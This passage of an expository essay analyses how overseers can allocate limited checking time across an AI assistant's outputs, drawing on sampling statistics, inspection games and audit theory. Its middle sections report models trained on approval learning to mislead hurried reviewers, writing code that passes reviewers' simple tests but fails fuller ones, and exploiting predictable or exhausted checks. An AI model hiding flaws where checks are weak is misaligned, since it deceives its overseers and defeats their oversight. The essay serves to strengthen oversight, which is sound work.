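and the average over the whole batch is the estimated error rate. It is unbiased however poor the judge is, although a poor judge makes it less precise. If every output has the same chance of selection, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

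The estimate is most precise when *π*, an output's chance of being checked, is proportional to the square root of the average squared difference between *Y* and *f* for outputs of that kind. With yes-or-no verdicts, that is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong. Suppose that in the batch of 2,000, the judge is unsure about 400 outputs and wrong on 13% of them, and confident about the other 1,600 and wrong on 0.5% of them. Mistakes are 26 times as common in the unsure group, so each output there should have about five times the chance of a check (the square root of 26). With 100 checks, 56 go to the unsure group and 44 to the confident one, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points.

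The checks that best measure the error rate are different from those that would catch the most errors. If the judge is rightly certain that an output is faulty, the overseer learns almost nothing new about the error rate by checking it, but someone still has to fix it.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research. It could reach the same precision as ordinary random sampling with over 80% fewer labels, but part of that reduction comes from having a predictive model at all, rather than from choosing which items to label.

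Active testing, a closely related method, estimates a fixed model's average error on a set of test questions from grades on only a few of the answers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) says that the computing needed to choose which answers to grade had been a significant barrier with large models. It reports accurate estimates with less computing, and a way to tell during a test how well the method is working. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling, and compares it with uniform sampling on four benchmarks with 100 labels each.

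### Learning where the AI is unreliable

Choosing which outputs to check is easier if the overseer already knows which kinds of work the AI gets wrong. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to learn this while spending the labeling budget. In its setting, a firm has many quantities to estimate, an AI prediction for each case, and a limited number of human labels. Each kind of task has a difficulty *A*, which is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. After *n* labels, the variance of the estimate is *A*/*n*.

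One more label reduces that variance by about *A*/*n*². If *w* is the importance of the task and *c* the cost of a label, the next label should go to the task with the highest value of

*wA*/(*cn*²).

Suppose contracts are four times as difficult as meeting summaries, and both have the same importance and cost. After ten labels each, the next label on a contract is worth four times as much as the next label on a summary. This advantage shrinks as contracts get more labels, and it disappears once they have twice as many as summaries. The policy arrives at the same Neyman allocation, one label at a time.

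*A* is unknown, so the policy starts with three labels for every task and updates its estimates after each new one. It also adds a bonus to the estimated difficulty of tasks with few labels. Without the bonus, a hard task that happened to look easy in its first three labels could go a long time without another label.

Ye and colleagues compared the policy with giving every task the same number of labels, using the same AI-assisted estimate in both cases. They also compared it with an ideal allocation made with the difficulties known from the start.

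| | Simulated data | Real survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 questions | 68 questions |
| AI predictions | Simulated, of varying quality | GPT-4.1-mini imitating each respondent |
| Fewest labels needed to match equal allocation | 22.7% fewer | 4.5% fewer |
| Expected error above the ideal with 2,000 labels, equal allocation | 36.4% | about 10% |
| Expected error above the ideal with 2,000 labels, learned allocation | 3.4% | 2.1% |

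The gain on the real survey was small because even the ideal allocation would have reduced the expected error only modestly, although the hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest. The policy was more useful when questions differed in importance. When the researchers gave the survey questions invented, unequal weights, the policy's error was between 3% and 15% lower than with equal allocation. When importance, cost and difficulty varied together, with the costs also invented, it was up to 40% lower.

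With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate on the survey. The policy did worse mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers happened to be nearly all the same, it classed the question as easy and shifted labels to other questions while its estimate was still wrong.

Overseers could run into this problem more often, because most outputs are sound. If an assistant makes errors in 1% of its contract summaries, there is a 79% chance that the first 24 an overseer checks will all be sound, so finding no errors in them is only weak evidence that contracts are safer than other work. The experiment also used survey questions about opinions and choices, not about whether an AI's work contained an error, so it doesn't show how much a review team would save.

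### Skimming a thousand to check twenty

When errors are rare, the overseer may care more about finding a few of them than about estimating their rate. They can skim every output, or have a model do so, and verify only the most suspicious ones. In *Epistemic Throughput*, Lei You (2026) derives a limit on how much this can help.

The limit depends on how much the skim reveals, measured in bits of information. If 1% of outputs contain an error, an overseer who knows nothing else has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each one. A skim that provides 0.001 bits removes about 1.2% of that uncertainty on average. Let *p* be the share of outputs with an error, *J* the information from the skim, *K* the number of outputs skimmed and *B* the number verified. The share of verified outputs that contain an error is then at most

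*p* + √(ln 2 × *JK*/(2*B*)).

With *K* = 1,000, *B* = 20, *p* = 1% and *J* = 0.001, the second term is √0.0173, or 13.2%, so the hit rate is at most about 14%. Twenty checks would then find up to 2.8 errors on average, compared with 0.2 if the overseer chose at random. By this formula, even a skim that reveals very little could make each check up to fourteen times as productive.

The formula's ceiling is higher than it needs to be here, though. The proof first limits how much the outputs chosen for verification can differ from the rest, then applies a standard inequality that is loose when errors are rare. Solving the first step exactly with the same numbers lowers the ceiling to about 4.5%, or 0.9 errors in twenty checks. If the suspicion scores follow a bell curve, You's approximation for weak screening gives a hit rate of about 2%, or 0.4 errors. That is still twice the rate from choosing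 at random, but it leaves more than nine of the batch's ten errors undetected.

| How the overseer chooses 20 of 1,000 outputs | Share that contain an error | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 0.2 |
| Weak skim, bell-curve scores | about 2% | 0.4 |
| Weak skim, tighter ceiling | about 4.5% | 0.9 |
| Weak skim, ceiling from the formula | about 14% | 2.8 |
| Perfect skim | 50% | 10 |

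The overseer verifies only the highest-scoring outputs, so the benefit of skimming more outputs depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 20 of 1,000 outputs average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20 of 100,000 average only 3.8. If the distribution has a heavy tail, very high scores are much more common than on a bell curve, and the same increase in skimming can raise the average much further. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, it rises from 4.7 standard deviations above the mean to 21.

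A general quality rating from 1 to 10 is unlikely to single out a few outputs for attention, since most will score 6, 7 or 8. A search for cited court cases that don't exist is more promising, because it gives no reason to suspect most outputs but a very strong reason to suspect a few. If doubling the number of outputs skimmed doesn't turn up noticeably stronger candidates for review, more skimming probably won't help. Extreme scores are useful only if they reflect real errors, so the overseer also has to check whether the top candidates are wrong more often than other outputs.

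### Errors that screening cannot see

Any method that relies on suspicion is worst at catching errors that look safe. In the batch of 2,000, the judge was wrong on eight of the 1,600 outputs it was confident about, or one in 200. Suppose its confidence scores implied a rate of only one in 10,000. An overseer who trusted the scores would give those 1,600 outputs only about 10 of the 100 checks.

The standard error then rises from 1.2 points to 1.9, worse than the 1.7 from choosing at random. The overseer probably won't notice, because 95% of the time the checks find none of the eight mistakes. When they do find one, it counts as 160 outputs and moves the estimated error rate by eight points.

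Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew survey, using a model to predict each person's answer. When they trained the model on little data, its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing people by those scores gave a less precise estimate than choosing at random. GPT-4o's scores caused similar problems in tasks such as labelling misinformation, because the model was often overconfident.

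The usual remedy is to choose some checks at random, regardless of the scores. Zrnic and Candès mix the score-based probabilities with a uniform rate, and give the two equal weight by default when they choose labels one at a time. In the example, an equal mix raises the number of checks on confident outputs from 10 to 45 and brings the standard error back to 1.2 points, even though the scores are as misleading as before.

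Li and colleagues use the data to set the mix of random and score-based selection. They label an initial set of cases, estimate where the model makes mistakes, and move closer to random selection when that estimate is unreliable. In their experiments this was essentially never worse than either method alone, though the result depends on how much unreliability they allow for. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into selection probabilities, with the aim of making the final estimate as precise as possible.

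Checking a minimum share of outputs at random is much better for estimating the error rate than for catching any particular error. If the overseer randomly checks 2% of the outputs that look safe, a particular hidden error has a 98% chance of getting through. With eight such errors a week, the overseer has a 15% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 96% chance within twenty weeks. Random checks can therefore reveal a recurring error that the screening misses, and the overseer can then screen for it. If a rare error would be disastrous the first time, the overseer needs to check every output where it could occur.

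The random checks also need to cover each kind of work separately. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a service in which a cheap AI judge scores every answer and a more expensive one scores a sample. Quality fell in a single topic, in a way the cheap judge could not detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the answers, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates.

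In that experiment, evidence from the expensive judge was the best guide to when to spend more. The monitor sampled every topic at a minimum rate and sampled a topic more heavily as signs of decline built up. This cost between 21% and 28% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. One method that used the cheap judge's scores to decide when to sample more cost almost 90% as much. Another never reacted to the decline because the cheap judge rated the declining answers too highly.

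For the faintest declines, however, Yitao Li found that adaptive sampling only matched a constant rate with the same budget. Li connects this with a theoretical result in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), that sampling by uncertainty is eventually no better than a constant rate for estimating an average. That result can't hold in every case, because Zrnic and Candès's formula gives a gain whenever the judge is known to be less reliable on some outputs than on others. But an overseer who has no evidence that the uncertainty scores track mistakes loses little by starting with a constant rate.

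Even scores that once tracked mistakes can stop doing so when a provider updates the judge. Yitao Li detects this with a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals, and since the answers and labels stay the same, any lasting shift in the gap between its scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with a newer one partway through, the method correctly detected a change in the judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

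## What if the assistant adapts to the checks?

The kinds of errors in an assistant's reports can change over time, because developers often train a model on people's judgments of its work. A model trained this way may come to make fewer of the errors that reviewers catch and more of the ones they miss.

### Training on approval

Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An output with an error that the raters miss gets as much reward as a sound one.

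Suppose the raters recalculate every percentage in a report but never open a source. Training will then make wrong percentages rarer but won't reduce invented sources, and it will make them more common if they make reports more convincing. This can happen without the assistant intending anything or knowing how the raters work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this sense: a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

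Flattery is a familiar example of an assistant adapting to the checks. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

### Three minutes per question, ten per program

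An early experiment tested what happens when the people giving approval are short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to decide whether it was right, enough time to read about a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed. In the other task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

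Training made people approve more outputs, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
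| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model built for the task, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The programs are the clearest example of how a reviewer's routine can shape errors. Reviewers in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, which number about 34 per problem. Wrong programs typically failed the reviewer's first test before training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, even though the training had never used those tests. On one problem, the untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, while the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote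 but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small functions. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the extra effort didn't prevent more mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Training with a better check seems to remove much of the problem.

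### What a failed replication changes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to reproduce one of the two question-answering results and found serious problems in the original code. The training process cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could learn to reward arguments that sounded right but not to tell which answer was right. In their reruns of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

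Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues reply, in a version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that other developers also shorten training texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a person with little time can't check every answer against a long text.

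The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. They better fit the narrower claim that training against a judge who can't look at the source favours persuasion. That is still a relevant warning for an overseer who only reads.

The programming result has held up better. The training process shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they question how much this experiment shows about it. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a reviewer would be misled today.

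### When a hidden flaw stops paying

An overseer who expects errors to shift towards unchecked places faces a problem that game theorists have studied since the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to deter someone from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications of these games in arms control, auditing and environmental monitoring.

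Suppose that, compared with sound work, a hidden flaw gains the assistant *b* if the overseer misses it and loses *L* if the overseer catches it. The overseer checks each output with probability *p*, and a check finds the flaw with probability *d*. On average the flaw gains (1 − *pd*)*b* − *pdL*, so hiding it doesn't pay when

*pd* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *L*).

With *b* = 1 and *L* = 4, the overseer needs to catch at least a fifth of the flaws. If a check finds half of them, the overseer has to apply it to at least 40% of outputs. A perfect check would bring this down to 20%. A check that finds fewer than a fifth of the flaws isn't enough even if the overseer applies it to every output.

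To deter flaws, short checks on many outputs can be better than long checks on a few. Suppose the overseer has 200 minutes for 100 outputs, finding a flaw takes five minutes on average, and detection follows the exponential curve. Five-minute checks on 40 outputs catch 25% of flaws, which is enough for deterrence, while ten-minute checks on 20 outputs catch only 17%.

But short checks can also miss flaws that take longer to find, as the reviewers' quick tests did in the programming experiment. If a five-minute check could never find a certain flaw and a ten-minute check found it 86% of the time, deterring it would take ten-minute checks on 24 outputs, or 240 minutes. The overseer doesn't have that long, but they could still make a few checks long enough to learn whether such flaws exist.

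A flaw that recurs is easier to catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three. An assistant's errors often come from habits, so the same reasoning applies to a single week's reports. Suppose all fifty reports contain the same kind of flaw. An overseer who picks five at random and uses a check that finds half of such flaws has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. Finding one helps most if the overseer then looks for the same flaw in the other reports.

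### Predictable checks

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains that the inspector in such a game would rather not inspect someone who is obeying the rule, and the person under inspection would rather break it when no inspector is coming. If both follow fixed plans, one of them always has a reason to change, so the only stable solution is for both to act at random.

The overseer of the 40-claim report has time to verify 12 claims. If they always verify the first 12, they will never catch an error in the other 28. Training on those verdicts would make errors rarer at the beginning of reports but not elsewhere. Choosing 12 at random gives every claim a 30% chance of being checked.

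Risk-based selection can be predictable too. If the overseer checks only the claims the assistant marks as uncertain, a false claim stated confidently always gets through. Training on the overseer's verdicts would then reward confidence, and the uncertainty marks would become less useful. Random checks on confident claims, which the overseer already needs to estimate the error rate, also reduce this reward.

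An overseer also becomes predictable after running out of checks. In von Stengel's model, the person under inspection sees each visit and knows how many remain. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over three days, and the penalty for a violation is as large as the gain. The best plan is to visit on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/3 if the visit is still unused, and otherwise on the third. The visit then falls on the last day half the time, because an early visit leaves the remaining days free for violations. An agent in a long working session could be in a similar position if it could tell from its record of the session when the overseer had stopped checking.

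### Announcing a random policy

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers an inspector who can announce a random policy in advance instead of keeping the rate of checking secret. The inspector says how likely a visit is, but not when it will happen.

This example keeps *b* = 1 and *L* = 4 and uses a check that finds half of the flaws. Each check takes the overseer 5 minutes, a missed flaw wastes 50 minutes, and a caught flaw takes 10 minutes to repair. Checking a flawed output therefore saves 20 minutes on average, before subtracting the time for the check, so checking is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of outputs are flawed. If flaws are rarer than that, the overseer stops checking and the assistant gains from producing them again, whereas if they are more common, the overseer checks everything and the assistant no longer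 gains. The game is in equilibrium when 25% of outputs are flawed and the overseer checks 40% of outputs.

An overseer can do much better by committing to check 40% of outputs, however few flaws turn up. The assistant then gains nothing by hiding a flaw, and according to von Stengel's analysis it should produce sound work. An overseer who wants to be sure of this can check slightly more than 40%.

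| How the overseer decides | Penalty *L* | Outputs checked | Outputs with a flaw | Average loss per output (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 4 | 40% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Case by case | 9 | 20% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Committed in advance | 4 | 40% | 0% | 2 |
| Committed in advance | 9 | 20% | 0% | 1 |

If the overseer can't commit to a rate of checking in advance, a harsher penalty makes the overseer check less, and the share of flawed outputs stays the same, at the level where a check is barely worthwhile. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues derive the same result for a pair of models in training, one that solves problems and one that audits the solutions. In their equations, the share of good solutions at the balance point depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs, and a harsher penalty for the solver reduces auditing.

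Announcing the policy helps only if the overseer has time to reach the threshold. With 20 checks for 100 outputs, the overseer could announce a rate of only 20%, and the assistant would still gain from hiding flaws at the lower penalty. The overseer could instead commit to checking 40% of the 50 outputs where a flaw would do the most harm, and accept less protection for the rest.

The overseer also has to keep to the policy. If it works, the overseer will find nothing in check after check, and skipping the next one will seem sensible. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that random policies are also hard to enforce, because it is extremely difficult for anyone else to tell whether the auditor is following them. An organisation could reduce this problem by having a computer select outputs at random and record each check.

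Some overseers may want to see a whole batch before setting the rates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which models an agency that checks applicants' claims about their assets, finds that under one of its assumptions, waiting has no advantage over fixing the rates in advance.

### Random audits and rewards for honesty

Economists reached the idea of random audits differently, by asking how to write a contract when only one side knows the facts. In Townsend's *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification* (1979), people know their own income, and anyone else has to pay to verify it. An insurer in this position wouldn't want to verify every small loss, which helps explain why policies often leave customers to cover those losses themselves.

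Verifying every large claim can also be wasteful, because a smaller chance of an audit may be enough to keep people honest. Mookherjee and Png found that, in very general circumstances, a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true.

The reward has the same effect as a larger penalty. In the example with *b* = 1 and *L* = 4, suppose an output also earns a bonus of 1 whenever it passes a check. A flawed output also gets the bonus if the check misses the flaw. The overseer then needs to catch a sixth of the flaws instead of a fifth, so it can check 33% of outputs instead of 40%.

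*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyses a manager who delegates work and inspects some of it at random, for example 10% of the software modules that pass an initial evaluation. In theory, the manager can keep lowering the chance of inspection while raising the payment for inspected work in proportion. But the largest possible payment would eventually exceed any real budget, and the chance of receiving any payment would shrink towards zero, which would put off anyone who dislikes risk.

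### Checking one part of a case

Sometimes the only penalty the overseer can impose is refusing the work. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who always wants a listener to say yes. The speaker knows everything relevant, but the listener has time to verify only one part of it. The listener must choose a rule that leads to as few wrong decisions as possible.

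In one of their examples, a job candidate has held two similar jobs. The employer wants to hire the candidate if their average performance was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer. Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1.

| Employer's rule | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| Always check the same job, and hire if the score is at least 1/2 | 25% |
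| Ask for both scores, toss a coin to choose which to check, and hire if that score is as reported | 25% |
| Let the candidate choose the job, and hire if the score is at least 2/3 | 16.7% |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better than the last one. Letting the candidate choose is useful because it directs the employer to the strongest evidence. The bar has to be higher than 1/2 because the employer knows the candidate will choose the better job. Similarly, an overseer with time to verify one argument for a recommendation could ask the assistant for its best one and hold it to a higher standard than they would expect of the average argument.

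Choosing at random which claim to verify starts to help when a recommendation rests on three claims. Suppose the recommendation is sound if at least two of the claims are true, and each is as likely to be true as false. The assistant names two claims as true, and the overseer can verify one of them. If the overseer always verifies the first one named, an assistant with only one true claim can name it first and pass the check every time. The overseer then makes the wrong decision in 37.5% of cases. If the overseer instead tosses a coin to choose between the two claims after the assistant has named them, the error rate falls to 18.75%. The best rule without random selection has an error rate of 25%.

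Choosing at random what to check can also help when the case rests on how two facts compare. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. The judge can't establish a contradiction from one testimony alone, but if the lawyer must describe both before the judge picks one at random, the lawyer risks being caught if he misreports either.

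When there are two facts to choose from, the listener has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, so it doesn't need the kind of commitment an inspector needs. But the model assumes that the speaker knows the truth, and an assistant often doesn't know which of its claims are false. Its honest mistakes can be in the argument it considers strongest.

### Where the comparison with taxpayers breaks down

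An assistant in everyday use usually can't adjust to a rejected report the way taxpayers can adjust to news of a fine, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Rejecting its report on Monday doesn't affect Tuesday's report unless someone changes its instructions, stores the verdict where the assistant can use it, or trains it again. Until then *L* is effectively zero, so random checks don't deter anything, though they still catch errors and measure how common they are.

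During training, the developer can penalize bad work by lowering the reward, and a similar threshold applies. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, the chance of an audit multiplied by the difference between the rewards for good and bad work has to exceed what the assistant gains from bad work. But the developer doesn't know that gain, and it may change. Training also responds to the rewards the assistant has received, so announcing a policy has no effect on it unless the checks take place. A very large penalty that the developer rarely applies has a related weakness, because most training examples then carry no information about the flaw.

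The balance between violations and checks may never settle either. As the solving model improves, the auditing model gains less from auditing, and when audits become rare, bad solutions become worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards for both models during training. In coding tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, this cut hallucinated solutions by 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. When they trained the solving model without an auditor, it eventually declined to answer almost every problem, so a penalty for wrong answers can lead a model to stop answering instead of improving its work.

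Checks that feed into training also stop being a fair measure of quality. If a developer rewards programs for passing two tests, the share that pass them will rise whether or not the programs improve. Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement, but the programming experiment suggests that these checks must also differ in kind from the ones used in training. Reviewers wrote their own tests, which were not used in training, but these were as simple as the tests in the reward, and wrong programs passed them. The benchmark's full set of tests still exposed the errors.

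A check that works well on one kind of flaw may be useless for measuring another. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through training with ordinary rewards. An overseer who wants to know whether training has changed the kinds of errors a model makes could give a small random sample of outputs a slow, expert review and keep the results out of training.

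## How should an hour be split among the three?

The overseer of the 40-claim report has one hour to split among reading, questioning and verifying. The general rule is to spend the next minute wherever it will most improve the decision. If the best split uses all three activities, the last minute on each must be worth the same, because otherwise the overseer could gain by moving a minute from one to another. An activity should get no time if even its first minute would be worth less than the last minute on the others. The overseer should stop when no activity is worth another minute, as with a single check.

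### Time spent preparing to check

In *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, Nakai (1987) works out how a searcher should divide a fixed time between searching and making the search faster. An overseer who asks the assistant for sources before checking its claims is likewise using some of the time to make the checking faster.

Suppose that finding an error takes 60 minutes on average without preparation, and that each minute of preparation adds a tenth of the original search speed. An overseer with an hour should then prepare for 25 minutes, which makes the search 3.5 times as fast, and search for the other 35. At that point, one more minute of searching is worth 3.5 minutes at the original speed, and so is one more minute of preparation, which would add a tenth of the original speed for 35 minutes. With an exponential detection curve, the chance of finding an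 error that is present is 87% with this split, compared with 63% if the overseer searches for the whole hour without preparing. An overseer with ten minutes or less in total should skip the preparation.

Nakai also proves that the searcher loses nothing by doing all the preparation first, and should never prepare to search a place they won't search. An overseer with time to check ten claims should therefore ask for sources for only those ten, unless asking about all 40 takes no longer. But in Nakai's model, the searcher learns only whether they have found the object. An overseer who opens three of the assistant's sources may also learn that they are useless, and may then want to go back and ask for better ones.

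### When the next minute looks worthless

An overseer can't simply apply the rule one minute at a time, because some checks, including reading, start slowly. The first minute of reading may be worth nothing, while a minute spent verifying a random claim might expose an error. An overseer who always chose the best immediate return would never start reading, even if reading would make every later check more productive.

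Two checks can also be useful only when done together. Suppose a report compares figures from two tables, each equally likely to be in dollars or euros, and the comparison is valid only if the currencies match. Looking up one table's currency leaves the chance of a match at 50%, but looking up both shows whether they match. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses an example with this structure to explain informational complements, which are worth more together than separately. Informational substitutes are the opposite. For example, if two sources report the same fact, the second adds nothing.

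Weak evidence causes a similar problem. Say an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an output is wrong and will reject it only if that chance exceeds 50%. If each worrying answer from the assistant triples the odds of an error, the first raises the chance to 25% and the second to 50%, so the overseer would reject the output only after a third.

Radner and Stiglitz (1984) found that the first small amount of information can have no value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that useful information must then have increasing returns over some range. Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that this depends on how people measure and choose information. If they always get the most useful information for a given amount, returns don't increase, and the first small amount is worth something. An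 overseer who checks one claim thoroughly has a small chance of finding decisive evidence, whereas glancing at all 40 may produce only doubts too vague to change a decision.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies the same problem for programs that decide how much to calculate before acting. A program that considers only the next step tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several steps. But the paper proves that if one more step is worthwhile by itself, continuing is always right. An overseer who considers only the next check can therefore rely on a judgment to continue, but not on a judgment to stop. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), considering only the next step is fully reliable when each step improves the decision less than the one before.

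Hay and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average time. If knowing the truth for certain would save 60 minutes on average, the best plan takes at most 60 minutes on average, though it may occasionally take longer.

Comparing whole plans for the hour is safer than comparing single minutes. No single formula works for every case. *NOVA* makes this point about dividing resources between generating and verifying discoveries, where the best split depends on how many resources verification takes and how accurate it is.

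### When one activity helps another

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that one source of information can reduce the value of another only if the first might change the decision by itself. If it can't, the second source is on average at least as valuable as before.

In one of their examples, the first source is worth nothing alone but makes the second 25% more valuable, because it makes one of three possibilities less likely and the second source distinguishes the other two well. In another example, both sources help with the same choice, and consulting the first reduces the value of the second from 2.5 to about 0.09.

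Reading often resembles the first example. A vague suspicion about a claim may not be enough to reject a report, but the overseer can use it to decide where to check. Asking the assistant about a figure after looking it up in the accounts is more like the second. But the theorem leaves out the time each source takes, so reading can make every check more valuable and still not be worth 20 minutes.

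### Four plans for the 40-claim report

Suppose a reader marks ten claims as suspicious, and each of the two false claims has a 50% chance of being among them. In plan A, the overseer spends the whole hour verifying 12 random claims. In plan B, they read for 20 minutes and then verify eight of the ten suspicious claims, chosen at random. In plan C, they read for 20 minutes, spend ten minutes getting sources for the suspicious claims, and then verify all ten at three minutes each. In plan D, they skip the reading, spend 15 minutes getting sources for 15 random claims, and then verify those at three minutes each.

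| Plan | Reading (minutes) | Getting sources (minutes) | Verifying (minutes) | Claims verified | Chance of finding at least one false claim | False claims found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 60 | 12 | 52% | 0.6 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 64% | 0.8 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 62% | 0.75 |

If the overseer flags each false claim with probability *f* while reading, they find it under plan B with probability 0.8*f*, because they verify eight of the ten flagged claims. Their chance of finding at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − 0.8*f*)². Under plan C, it is 1 − (1 − *f*)². The next table shows how much these chances depend on *f*.

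| Chance that reading flags a false claim | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no better than chance) | 52% | 36% | 44% | 62% |
| 38% | 52% | 52% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 52% | 64% | 75% | 62% |
| 70% | 52% | 81% | 91% | 62% |

Plan B beats plan A only if reading flags more than about 38% of false claims. Marking ten claims at random would flag 25% of them. Skipping the reading leaves time for 50% more checks, so flagged claims have to be about 1.5 times as likely to be false as claims picked at random. The same threshold applies when the overseer asks for sources, so plans C and D also perform equally well at 38%.

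Nobody has measured this probability for an ordinary reader of AI reports. An organisation could estimate it by planting false claims, but if the true figure were 50%, it would need about 70 planted claims to rule out 38% with 95% confidence.

Plan B also allows slightly too much time for reading. The overseer never checks two of the flagged claims, so the time spent finding them is wasted. If suspicious claims are spread evenly through the report, the overseer could read four-fifths of it in 16 minutes, flag eight claims, verify all eight and have the same 64% chance with four minutes left over. That wouldn't work if noticing a false claim required comparing it with something in the unread fifth.

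### If the sources hide errors

Plan C depends on sources that the assistant supplies. If those sources make a fifth of the false claims look true, plan C's probability of finding each false claim falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as plan B's. This threshold does not depend on *f*. If the sources make more than about 39% of the false claims look true, plan C does worse than the random checks in plan A.

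*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of supporting information. People judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from conservation articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some people had the whole article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some had an AI-written explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanations made people faster. Accuracy with the paragraphs was comparable to accuracy with the full article, but the explanations led people to miss more errors. Plan C should therefore ask for passages rather than reasons to believe the claim.

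This only partly supports plan C, because ordinary search software picked the paragraphs. An assistant that misread a source might pick a passage that fits its misreading. Irons and colleagues also suggest that people may need the full source for more complex answers.

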